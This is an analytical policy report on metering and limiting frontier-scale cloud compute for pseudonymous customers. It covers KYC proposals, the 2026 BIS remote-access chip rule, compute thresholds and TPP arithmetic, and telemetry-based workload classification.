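# Measuring and Limiting Frontier-Scale Cloud Compute Without Identifying the Customer

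## Renting AI chips under a pseudonym, and three ways to count their use

In cloud computing, a company that owns data centres, called the provider, rents its computers to customers over the Internet. Customers run their own software on the machines and pay for the time. The most important machines for artificial intelligence are accelerators, which are chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), built for the vast numbers of multiplications and additions in AI work. Developers need them to train a model and then for inference, which means running the finished model for users. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of accelerators running for weeks or months, and a developer that does not own that many has to rent them.

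Before training starts, nobody can tell from a model's design how capable it will be. But larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a provider can count computation as it happens. Several laws therefore now impose requirements on models trained with more than a set number of operations.

Most plans for enforcing such laws through the cloud start by identifying the customer. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider verifies the customer's legal identity, and often that of its owners, and keeps its records under that identity. But a provider might be able to measure and limit a customer's large-scale use while knowing the customer only by a pseudonym. This is hardest when one customer has many accounts. No one seems to have built or designed a complete system of this kind, so any assessment has to rely on parts built for other purposes and on inference about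 how well they would work together.

Customers could have ordinary reasons for wanting to rent AI chips under a pseudonym. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study by Heim, Fist and colleagues of the role providers could play in AI regulation, notes that many of the largest providers build AI models themselves or have close ties to a company that does. A start-up may not want a rival to see how much it is training, and when.

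### How customers rent accelerators, and how providers cap them

The simplest way to rent is on demand. The customer opens an account, starts a machine and pays until it stops. Providers bill this use by increments ranging from seconds to hours, according to Heim and colleagues. Customers can also reserve machines for days or months at a time. This suits large training runs, which need all their chips available at the same time and close together on a fast network.

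Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out machines through its EC2 service and sells reservations of this sort as "Capacity Blocks". According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, a customer can book up to eight weeks ahead and for up to 182 days. The limit is 64 machines in one block and 256 across several. A 2024 AWS product page, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML*, lists 64 machines as having 512 GPUs, so 256 machines of that type would have 2,048.

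Some customers rent from a reseller, which rents capacity in bulk from the data centre's owner, lets it out in smaller pieces and handles its own sign-ups. The owner's records then contain a single large account for the reseller, and any customer names are in the reseller's files. Heim and colleagues describe rules that the US Commerce Department proposed in early 2024, which would also have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to identify their customers.

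Providers already cap how much an account can rent. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, AWS sets a default quota for every new account in each of its geographical Regions, and a request that would take the account past its quota fails. The customer can then use less or ask for a higher quota. Google Cloud sets quotas for each project, a subdivision of a customer's account, and may raise them as the customer's use grows. For at least some of its GPU machines, it also applies a global quota on the total number of GPUs of all types in all regions.

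The companies adopted these caps to manage their own stock. AWS wants to keep machines available and stop customers from accidentally renting more than they need, according to AWS's *How do I increase my service quotas*. Google wants to protect its other users from sudden spikes. Neither reason concerns what a customer is building, but a limit on large-scale use would need a similar mechanism. The software compares a number on file for an account with the number in the request, and that step doesn't require a name.

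The units are less promising, because AWS counts its GPU quotas in virtual CPUs, which are shares of the ordinary processors that sit beside the accelerators. A regulator who adopted this quota unchanged would cap those processors rather than the capacity of the accelerators. In an example from AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*, a quota of 192 virtual CPUs is enough for two older machines, with sixteen Nvidia A100 chips in total, or one newer machine with eight B200s. The eight B200s have about 3.6 times the processing capacity of the sixteen A100s, on the measure that US export law uses.

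### What a provider has on file

Heim and colleagues spoke to several cloud providers and read the privacy policies of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and three smaller companies to find out what providers know about their customers. At sign-up, providers collect legal names, user names, email addresses, telephone numbers and sometimes a government identity document. For payment, they collect card or bank details and tax identifiers. They also record the network address, time, time zone, device type and language setting of each visit, along with web cookies that can describe sites visited earlier.

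The provider also records which hardware the customer requested and for how many hours, for billing. It collects telemetry (readings such as power draw and the traffic between machines) to keep its data centres running properly. It does not normally look at the customer's code or data, and its terms of service usually forbid this except for maintenance or when the law requires it.

Some of these records are much more reliable than others. Heim and colleagues judged that customers could fake much of the sign-up and network information. An email address is free, a paid relay can replace a network address, and a shell company can hold a bank account. They rated billing records of hardware and hours as very hard or impossible for a customer to alter, since the provider itself allocates the machines and tracks the time. A provider therefore knows how much an account used with more certainty than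 it knows who was behind the account. This is mildly encouraging for metering without names, but it is also a warning about KYC, which has to rely on the weaker records unless the provider investigates much further.

### With a name, with a label, or with neither

People often say "anonymous" for several different arrangements, and a limit works differently under each.

Use is identified when the provider has linked the account to a verified legal identity. For example, a pharmaceutical company is an identified customer if it signs a contract, shows its registration papers and names its owners before it rents a cluster.

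Use is pseudonymous when the account has a stable label but no verified identity. For example, a customer might open an account with a throwaway email address, pay in advance and use the same account every month. The provider does not know who the customer is, but it can tell exactly how much computing the account has used since January.

With anonymous use, the provider has neither the customer's name nor a lasting label for them. For example, a provider might sell vouchers for eight hours on one machine, require no account, and wipe the machine afterwards. It can still meter and limit what the machine does during those eight hours.

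Two acts are unlinkable when an observer cannot tell whether the same party performed both. For example, if a buyer spends one voucher this week and another next week, the two sessions are unlinkable if nothing in the payment, network address or timing connects them. Anonymity alone does not guarantee this. A provider can easily connect two anonymous sessions from the same home network address, and once it has connected enough of them, it has in effect built a pseudonymous account that the customer did not request.

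To enforce a limit on compute, a provider needs to link a customer's sessions more than it needs to know the customer's name. It can add up use under a meaningless label as well as under a legal name, but it cannot add up sessions it cannot connect, unless the entitlement to compute itself carries a count that the customer cannot reset. A pseudonym may also hide the customer from only some parties. Someone who pays by card under an invented user name is pseudonymous at most to the provider's engineers. The bank that issued the card has a verified name, and a court could order the bank to disclose it.

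### A limit on a party, a meter on an account

A limit on large-scale compute is meant to apply to a party, which may be a company, a laboratory, a government agency, or a group of people working together. Providers, however, measure use by account. An account's use matches the party's use when the party has just one account, and much of the discussion of cloud oversight assumes this without saying so.

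Heim and Egan (2023) argued for controlling rented compute in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department. A provider can shut off rented access at any moment, whereas a seller loses control of a chip on the day of the sale. Ordinary billing already lets the provider monitor and control how much compute each customer uses, and Heim and Egan argued that controls at this level don't sacrifice privacy because the provider collects this information anyway. This works for a single account, but applying it to a customer requires someone to work out which accounts belong to that customer. Heim and Egan relied on KYC for that step, so a scheme without KYC needs another way to do it.

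An account does not always correspond to one party. One party can spread its work over several accounts, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. A customer with 760 chips in four accounts of 190, for example, looks like four mid-sized customers. One account can also serve many parties, as with a reseller or a university that runs one account for all its departments. A cap tight enough to stop one large training run could then restrict two hundred students working independently through the same account.

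### Capacity, rate and total

Once it is settled whose use to count, there are three ways to count it. Capacity held is the amount of hardware a customer has available at a given moment. The rate of operations is how fast that hardware is working. Accumulated operations are the total work done over a period. A limit on any one of these leaves a lot of freedom in the other two.

A count of chips is the crudest measure of capacity, since one new chip can do the work of several old ones. US export law uses total processing performance (TPP) instead. By the definition in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the formula is

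TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions) × (bit length of the operation).

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the definition includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input, or in the longer input if they differ. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs across bit lengths, the highest value applies. The definition excludes the faster mode that many chips have for sparse matrices, which are tables of numbers with many zeros.

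Rate and total both come in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The total follows from four numbers:

operations = chips × peak rate × utilisation × time.

Utilisation here means the share of its theoretical peak performance that a chip achieves. It stays well below 100% in practice because chips wait for data and for each other; Heim and colleagues assumed 34% in one estimate. A provider can get the other three numbers in the formula from its bills, but has to assume or measure utilisation. The same formula without the time gives the rate of computation.

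Developers have a second route to the total. For the usual kind of language model,

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The 6 has a simple origin. As the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more. A model with 40 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text thus needs about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate leaves out crashed runs and repeated calculations, and in models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

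A provider that does not look at its customer's code does not know the number of parameters or tokens. If the customer declares them, the provider can compare the compute they imply with its own estimate from chip-hours, and a large gap would be a reason to ask questions. Heim and colleagues proposed similar checks, in which the developer reports its use and the provider tests the report against its records. The provider does not need the developer's name to make the comparison.

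### The thresholds in law

Current statutes on advanced models mostly count accumulated operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning toward the total. New York's RAISE Act of 2025 also uses 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

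The same order set a second threshold, for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. This threshold measured capacity as peak speed, and in 16-bit arithmetic it equals about 101,000 H100s, the Nvidia GPU that went on sale in 2022. US export rules also measure capacity. The rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, sets its threshold at 12 million aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

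The totals in these statutes refer to the training of one model, while an account's total covers everything the customer runs on it. A customer with a thousand chips may be training one large model, training twenty small ones, or serving a finished model to the public, and the bill looks the same in every case. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the account's total as an upper bound on any single job inside it. A low total rules out a training run of the size set in the statutes on that account, but a high one proves very little without some way of telling training from other work.

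### A worked example

The H100, for example, has a peak rate of about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of a little over 15,800. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an article by export lawyers, gives the figure as 15,832 and calculates that 758 H100s are enough to pass 12 million TPP.

Suppose a customer rents exactly 758 chips and runs them at 40% utilisation. Together they perform about 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second. Over ninety days, or 7.8 million seconds, that comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used for the 40-billion-parameter model described earlier. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 386 days. Reaching 10^26 would take more than ten and a half years, and the chips would be obsolete by then.

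A cluster just large enough to fall under the export rule is thus far too small to reach the California or New York threshold in any reasonable time. Reaching 10^26 operations in ninety days at the same utilisation takes about 32,500 H100s, or some 515 million TPP, which is 43 times the export threshold. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of around 60,000 H100s for ninety days at 34% utilisation. At the H100's peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, their assumptions give about 38,000, so they may have used a slower rate, nearer 630 trillion. Regulators should check published conversions between chips and operations before writing them into a rule.

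The largest AWS reservation falls in between. If all 256 machines had H100s, the customer would have 2,048 chips and about 32 million TPP. At 40% utilisation, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 143 days, within the 182 days that AWS allows. This calculation is based on published limits, not on any customer's actual use. It suggests that a standard cloud product could reach the threshold, though AWS may not have that many H100 machines free, and blocks in different buildings might be hard to join into one training run.

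### What precision and idle time do to the count

Developers choose how many bits to use for each number, and this choice distorts all of these measures to some degree. The common formats are FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that using fewer bits makes a chip faster but usually causes more errors in the calculations.

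TPP partly solves the problem because it multiplies speed by bit length. The H100 runs about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its TPP is about the same at either precision. A FLOP count doesn't adjust for bit length, because it counts an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one as one operation each. If the provider assumes 16-bit arithmetic but the customer with 758 H100s is training at 8 bits, the provider will record 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure, at equal utilisation, is 4.7 × 10^24, and it won't be able to detect the error from the bill.

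The correction in TPP also fails on newer chips. The National Law Review article puts Nvidia's B300 at about 54,000 TPP, so 223 of them pass the 12 million line. According to the Institute for Progress, the B300 performs three times as many operations per second at FP4 as at FP8. Together, these figures suggest that the 54,000 comes from the 4-bit speed, and that at 8 bits the chip would score only 36,000, so it would take 334 chips to pass the line. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress thought that most training did not yet use FP4. A laboratory that trains at FP8 would therefore reach the capacity line with a third fewer chips than if TPP were calculated at 8 bits.

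Lower precision also widens the gap between capacity and total operations. At 4 bits and 40% utilisation, 223 B300s would perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations in ninety days. That is four times the total for the 758 H100s at 16 bits, although both sets of chips have the same capacity of 12 million TPP.

Idle time is easier to understand and probably more common. Developers keep spare machines in case others fail, and clusters stand half empty between experiments. A reserved chip counts in full towards capacity whether it runs or not. A count of operations depends on where the utilisation figure comes from. A provider that assumes 40% utilisation for every billed hour will count operations that an idle cluster never performed, and will undercount those of a skilled team that reaches 55%. Measuring utilisation removes most of this error, but requires the provider to collect and keep more detailed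 telemetry about what its customer's chips are doing.

The table uses four hypothetical customers to show how much the results of the three measures can differ. All four use H100s at 16 bits, and the three active ones run at 40% utilisation. The threshold for capacity is 12 million TPP, and the threshold for total computation is 10^25 FLOP. No law sets a threshold for the rate, so the table uses the rate that would produce 10^26 FLOP in ninety days, about 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second.

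| Customer | Capacity held | Rate of operations (per second) | Accumulated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 758 chips, reserved for 90 days and never switched on | 12.0 million TPP: over | 0: under | 0: under |
| 758 chips, running for 90 days | 12.0 million TPP: over | 3.0 × 10^17: under | 2.3 × 10^24: under |
| 750 chips, running for 400 days | 11.9 million TPP: under | 3.0 × 10^17: under | 1.03 × 10^25: over |
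| 33,000 chips, running for one week | 522 million TPP: over | 1.31 × 10^19: over | 7.9 × 10^24: under |

A regulator worried about the largest models would most want to know about the customer with 33,000 chips, but a count of accumulated operations misses that customer for the entire first week. The customer with 750 chips stays below the capacity threshold for over a year and still passes the EU's threshold.

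A provider that knows its customers only by a label can check capacity by adding up the chips a customer holds now, but to track a total it has to recognise the same customer month after month. Someone who closes an account every few weeks and opens another resets the total each time, while the number of chips in use stays as high as before. Heim and colleagues advised providers to estimate speed as well as total for a similar reason. A developer could train a model in stages, through one account or provider after another, and keep every stage below the reporting line, but the rate of work would still be that of a very large run.

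A cap on capacity would therefore still work against a customer who switches from one account to another, but not against one who holds several at the same time. It would only slow down a patient customer with 750 chips. Nvidia has been releasing a new generation of chips about once a year, so a 400-day run would finish on hardware at least one generation behind.

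## The case for naming customers, and the rules that do so

A customer who opens a new account each month, or holds ten at once, can escape a limit that applies to each account separately. Governments usually respond by requiring know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a practice borrowed from banking. A cloud provider that knows who owns each account can group accounts by owner and count their combined use.

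### What a name adds

Some limits apply only to customers with certain owners, and no reading from a machine shows who owns the company using it. A training run draws the same power whether the customer's parent company is in Shanghai or Toronto. If the provider knows its customer only as account 4471, it can tell how many chips the account holds but not whether export law allows the provider to rent them to that customer. A pseudonymous scheme could at most offer an assurance from someone else who has checked the customer's ownership.

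Effective penalties also depend on knowing who the customer is. A provider can close a pseudonymous account, but the owner loses only the unused credit and can open another the same day. A government can fine a named company, prosecute its directors, or put it on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive certain goods. A provider could take a deposit from pseudonymous customers and keep it if they broke the rules, but a deposit large enough to deter the buyer of a frontier-scale training run would be far more than most universities and start-ups could afford.

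Names would also let several providers combine their records. Suppose a company rents 300 H100s from each of four providers. It holds 19 million TPP in total, but each provider sees only 4.75 million. If the providers all reported to a regulator, the regulator could add up the figures only if the records shared an identifier, such as a company registration number. Labels that each provider made up separately would not work. A label common to all providers might work as well as a name, but someone would have to make sure that each party gets only one, and the obvious way to do that is to check identities.

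A legal name is less useful for measuring a customer's total compute than it looks, though. A large corporate group can have hundreds of subsidiaries, each with its own name and registration number, and any of them can rent chips. To add up the group's use, a provider has to trace every subsidiary to the company at the top, which takes longer than checking a registration certificate and is easier to get wrong.

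### Proposals for checking compute customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply banking's know-your-customer model to compute providers. Providers would verify customers above a threshold, keep records, and report high-risk customers to the government. The government would set the threshold high enough to spare most developers and adjust it as the technology changed. Egan and Heim expected the scheme to give early warning of sudden advances in AI and to allow more precise export controls than a ban on selling chips. They later discussed export controls in their comment to the Commerce Department on rented chips.

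Early warning and export control require different information. For early warning, a government needs to know that somebody is training something very large and have a way to contact them. A stable pseudonym with a working message address might be enough for that. Export controls depend on the customer's nationality and ownership, which a pseudonym hides.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on a much wider group. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the account, and of those customers' ultimate owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal was based partly on a 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and partly on Executive Order 14110, which has since been rescinded. The department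 does not seem to have issued a final version.

Two years after the proposal, Congressman Josh Gottheimer drafted a bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026). It would require the department to write rules within 180 days that make American providers verify their foreign customers. If a customer had ties to a "specified foreign entity", a category from tax law, the verification would go to the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency. The draft sets no minimum account size either.

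The department was by then adding customer checks to its conditions for chip exports. A rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) requires the final recipient of certain chips licensed for China to run "rigorous" KYC checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

A broader bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill lapses if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

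### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Commerce Department went ahead without the new law. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, with 60 days afterwards for public comment. BIS issued the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

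The rule regulates chip exports rather than rental contracts. The new section 744.24 of the export regulations requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier has "knowledge" that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of remote computing to covered companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips concerned, and 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, as National Law Review explains, so a supplier with good reason for suspicion can't protect itself by not asking.

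The restriction still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre buys them for permitted customers and later rents more than the limit to covered companies, the bureau counts the change as a transfer that needs its own licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must warn buyers about the restriction when they ship chips without a licence.

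The limit applies across "linked data centres", so a provider can't avoid it by spreading a covered customer's computing over several buildings on one network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered customers from the rest, which requires knowing which customers are covered.

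Ownership is the most demanding part. Under a note to the section, suppliers are to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. According to National Law Review, the bureau wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. This check is wider than the licence test in the bureau's own summary, which concerns headquarters and ultimate parents. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore company and appoints half its directors, the company may have no Chinese parent in the ordinary sense, but the data centre still has to find out about the investor. Holland & Knight think the note extends "ultimate parent" to include control, and Jones Day describe the covered class as if ownership or control were enough.

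The data centre may also have to find out whom its customer is working for. The bureau says that computing is "for" a covered company when someone else uses it to train models for that company or to provide models to it. Computing used by a wholly French-owned start-up in France could therefore count towards the limit because of a contract with a client in Beijing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

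If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information to verify compliance, the rule treats this as a red flag. It then presumes that the supplier has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence. The rule does not directly require the data centre's customers to identify themselves, but in practice a data centre that wants more chips needs answers from them to give to its supplier.

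Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find it unclear which arrangements qualify for this transition period, and WilmerHale point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale note that the bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. The bureau now says that an older rule, section 744.23, has always covered a data centre if a covered company uses more than half of its computing.

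Neither the 12 million limit nor the ownership questions apply to data centres inside the United States. The National Law Review explains that chips installed there have not been exported. Gottheimer's draft bill concerns those data centres.

### A compute allowance for a class of customers

Section 744.24 is a licensing rule that works like an allowance. Covered companies may use up to 12 million TPP without a licence, and the bureau decides case by case whether to license anything above that. An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to an ordinary quota. It would have let suppliers ship each customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, according to National Law Review. The bureau never enforced it and has now formally withdrawn it.

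It's not entirely clear who shares the new allowance. The bureau's text refers in one place to "an entity" and in another to "companies". WilmerHale's summary counts the access of all covered companies together. On that reading, two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each in the same data centre would together exceed the limit, though each would be well under it if it had its own allowance.

On either reading, the allowance applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. A covered company that never took more than half of any centre's computing could apparently rent 700 H100s in each of five unconnected centres without passing the limit at any of them. It would then hold 3,500 chips, or about 55 million TPP. The most detailed identification rule for compute so far therefore uses names to sort customers into two classes, but not to add up a customer's use across providers,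 which is one of the best reasons for collecting names.

A pseudonymous scheme could reproduce only some parts of the rule. The last column of the table is inference, because nobody has tried such a scheme.

| Part of the rule | What the provider has to know | With pseudonymous customers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 12 million TPP | Which chips each account holds | Works, from billing records |
| Linked data centres | How its own sites connect | Works |
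| Change of use after the sale | When covered customers' share grows | Growth is visible, but not whose it is |
| Headquarters, parent and control | Who owns the customer | Fails unless a third party vouches |
| Computing on behalf of others | Whom the customer works for | Fails |
| Exemption for commercial recommender systems | That the chips do nothing else | Partly, if telemetry can show it |
| Licence to exceed the limit | Who is applying | Fails |

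The recommender exemption is for software that ranks or suggests products and content, as online shops and social networks do. It applies only if the computing is used exclusively for that purpose and the supplier reports the arrangement. A customer's name doesn't establish either condition, and since an online retailer could also train a language model, someone has to examine the work or take the retailer's word for it.

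The rule may also leave a little room for pseudonymous customers. Suppose a foreign data centre has 20,000 H100s and rents no more than 757 of them, in total, to such customers. Even if all of those customers were Chinese, they would hold just under 12 million TPP. The centre would be within the limit as long as it rented nothing to other covered companies, directly or through intermediaries. By this arithmetic, it could cap the group's total instead of checking who owns each customer.

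It is unclear whether the bureau would accept this. The note calls for information from KYC checks, and the bureau might treat a list of nameless accounts as a red flag even when the total is safe. The allowance for pseudonymous customers is also small. In this example it is under 4% of the data centre's chips, and with B300s it is only 222 chips, so a single large pseudonymous customer would use it all.

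### What identification costs, and whom it misses

Checking names burdens many customers to find a few. If the 12 million limit applies to covered companies together, even the smallest customers count toward it. A provider with 95 covered customers, each renting one server with eight H100s, has passed the limit, so it must know who owns all its small customers as well as its large ones. Rules for foreign customers have a similar effect, because a provider can't tell a foreign customer from a domestic one without checking both. Apart from any constitutional objection to collecting them, the checks also leave the provider with files on thousands of people whom no limit will ever affect.

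The government doesn't seem to know how many cloud customers are restricted. Gottheimer's bill would require the Commerce Department to report each year what percentage of cloud customers are specified foreign entities, and what percentage of those have malicious intent. Congress would have little reason to request these figures if it already had them. Without them, nobody can say how many customers a provider would have to check to catch one restricted customer.

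Banks have decades of experience with these checks, which the American government now proposes to relax. On the day the chip rule took effect, the Treasury's financial-crimes unit proposed to stop requiring banks to verify the owners behind every new account by default and to let them concentrate on riskier customers, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). At the same time, the Treasury was directing a rule that extends ownership checks to data centres. These positions are compatible if renting hundreds of advanced chips is itself a sign of risk. That would justify careful checks on large customers, but hardly on someone renting a single server.

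Identification can also fail to catch the customers who matter most. A front company has real registration papers, a real bank account and directors who will sign a declaration. The name on file is accurate, but the records don't show who controls the company. The bureau clearly expects this kind of trouble, since the same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion.

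Resellers cause a different problem, because a reseller may pass every check honestly while the data centre knows nothing about the companies that use the chips. The rule covers indirect access, so the data centre has to ask the reseller who those companies are. But it learns only what the reseller knows and chooses to pass on, and a chain of two or three resellers may cross as many jurisdictions. The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is not yet clear how often such chains will defeat it.

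Supporters of identification can answer that an imperfect check can still be useful. A front company takes money and time to set up, and it leaves directors, bank records and false declarations for investigators to start from when something goes wrong. A closed pseudonymous account may leave them very little. This is a good argument for having names available after an offence, but a weaker one for having every provider collect them beforehand, since a bank or registrar could hold the name and release it under a court order.

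Some limits don't depend on who the customer is. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is the same for a French company as for an American one, and so is the danger if a model of that size is badly made. If a government capped the size of training runs for everybody, ownership would matter only for linking accounts that belong to the same customer and for finding someone to punish. A provider could use its own records to apply the cap to each pseudonymous account, and ask for a name only when an account came near the cap. This method would miss a customer who kept several accounts well below the cap, and it would need a way to tell training from other work.

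## Measuring a workload without reading it

A provider can estimate how much computation a job performed, and whether it was training, inference or something else, without opening the customer's files. It can base these estimates on which machines the job used and for how long, how much electricity it drew, how hot the chips became and how much traffic passed between them. Engineers call the second estimate workload classification. The provider could make both estimates for a pseudonymous account.

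### From the bill to the chip

Heim and colleagues arranged the data a provider might use in levels, from the customer's order down to the code. Billing records, which every provider already keeps, are near the top and allow the crudest form of workload classification. Nobody can train a frontier model on eight chips, but a customer who asks for twenty thousand on one fast network may well intend to.

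Providers can also use the telemetry they already collect from the cluster, the group of linked machines on which a job runs. Heavy traffic between two machines suggests that they are working on the same job. Internet traffic helps distinguish a chatbot, which exchanges messages with its users all day, from a training run, which can go for weeks with little outside contact. A customer can rearrange a job to change these readings, but doing so will probably slow it down.

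Inside each machine, the provider can record how busy the accelerators are and how fast data moves in and out of their memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and heard that they often already collect cluster and machine readings to understand what customers run and to improve the service.

The bottom level is the workload itself, meaning the code, training data and settings. Providers don't normally collect any of it, and without it they can't check, for example, which data went into a model. Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove one fact about a job and keep the rest private. Recent accelerators, including the H100, can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't look into, and can sign a statement about what ran there. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated this for real training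 runs.

### How much computation took place

A provider can use the bill to calculate the maximum computation a customer could have done. A customer with 758 H100s can perform at most 5.8 × 10^24 operations in ninety days at 16 bits, even if every chip runs at its full theoretical speed throughout. The bill alone is therefore enough to rule out a 16-bit training run of 10^25 FLOP on that account in that time. At 8 bits the maximum is about 1.2 × 10^25, so the provider can't rule out a run of that size from the bill alone.

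For a better estimate, the provider has to know how heavily the chips were used. Accelerators have built-in counters that record this through measures such as the number of instructions executed. The readings can differ greatly from any standard assumption. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) reports that on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, average utilisation was about 47% in jobs on 33 to 512 GPUs, but the median in larger jobs was only about 20%. Even these figures need careful interpretation, because the usual utilisation counter measures the share of time a chip was active, which can be far higher than the share of its peak speed that it reached.

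Every operation uses electricity, so power draw may help check total computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how well this works against an operator who hides work behind declared work. They measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100, an older accelerator, under 60 combinations of number format, data location and data values. The energy ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on the most demanding values, so the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computation.

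From these measurements they calculated the most hidden work that a perfect power meter could fail to exclude. Let *h* be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up. The hidden work, as a fraction of that capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of

*h* × (*r*_high − *r*_low) / *r*_hidden + *b*  and  (1 − *h*) × *g*.

The first expression is an energy limit. The declared work could legitimately need anything from *r*_low to *r*_high in energy per operation, so an operator can run it at *r*_low and use the difference for hidden operations, which take *r*_hidden each. The term *b* allows for uncertainty about the machine's idle power. The second expression is the machine time left over, multiplied by *g*, the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work.

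For declared work at 16 bits and hidden work at 8 bits, *r*_high was 2.19 picojoules, *r*_low was 1.10 and *r*_hidden was 0.51. The idle term is about a quarter, and *g* is 2. The two limits meet when the declared work fills 42% of the machine. At that point, the meter could not rule out 1.16 times as many hidden operations as the machine could have performed in the declared format over the whole period.

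This worst case assumes that everything favours the operator at once. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed hid at least 0.41. The bound fell to 0.059 with the most extra checks they considered, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions. A cloud provider checking on a customer is in a better position than their inspector, since it can also read the chips' clocks and counters. But an outsider with only a power meter can't enforce a precise limit on total operations.

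### What makes training look different

A meter that estimates the amount of computation poorly can still be useful for identifying its type. When a model trains, it first processes some text, as in inference, and then works backwards to calculate how to adjust each parameter. This second step means training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. The chip then updates the parameters, and its power drops briefly because memory speed limits this step. In a large run, the chips also have to exchange results before any of them can continue, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster at the same time.

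Heim and colleagues cite early classifiers that used these signs to reach 95% accuracy on a public collection of about 3,000 jobs, but they warn against relying on this figure. Researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few types of machine and with standard software, and none came from customers with something to hide. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

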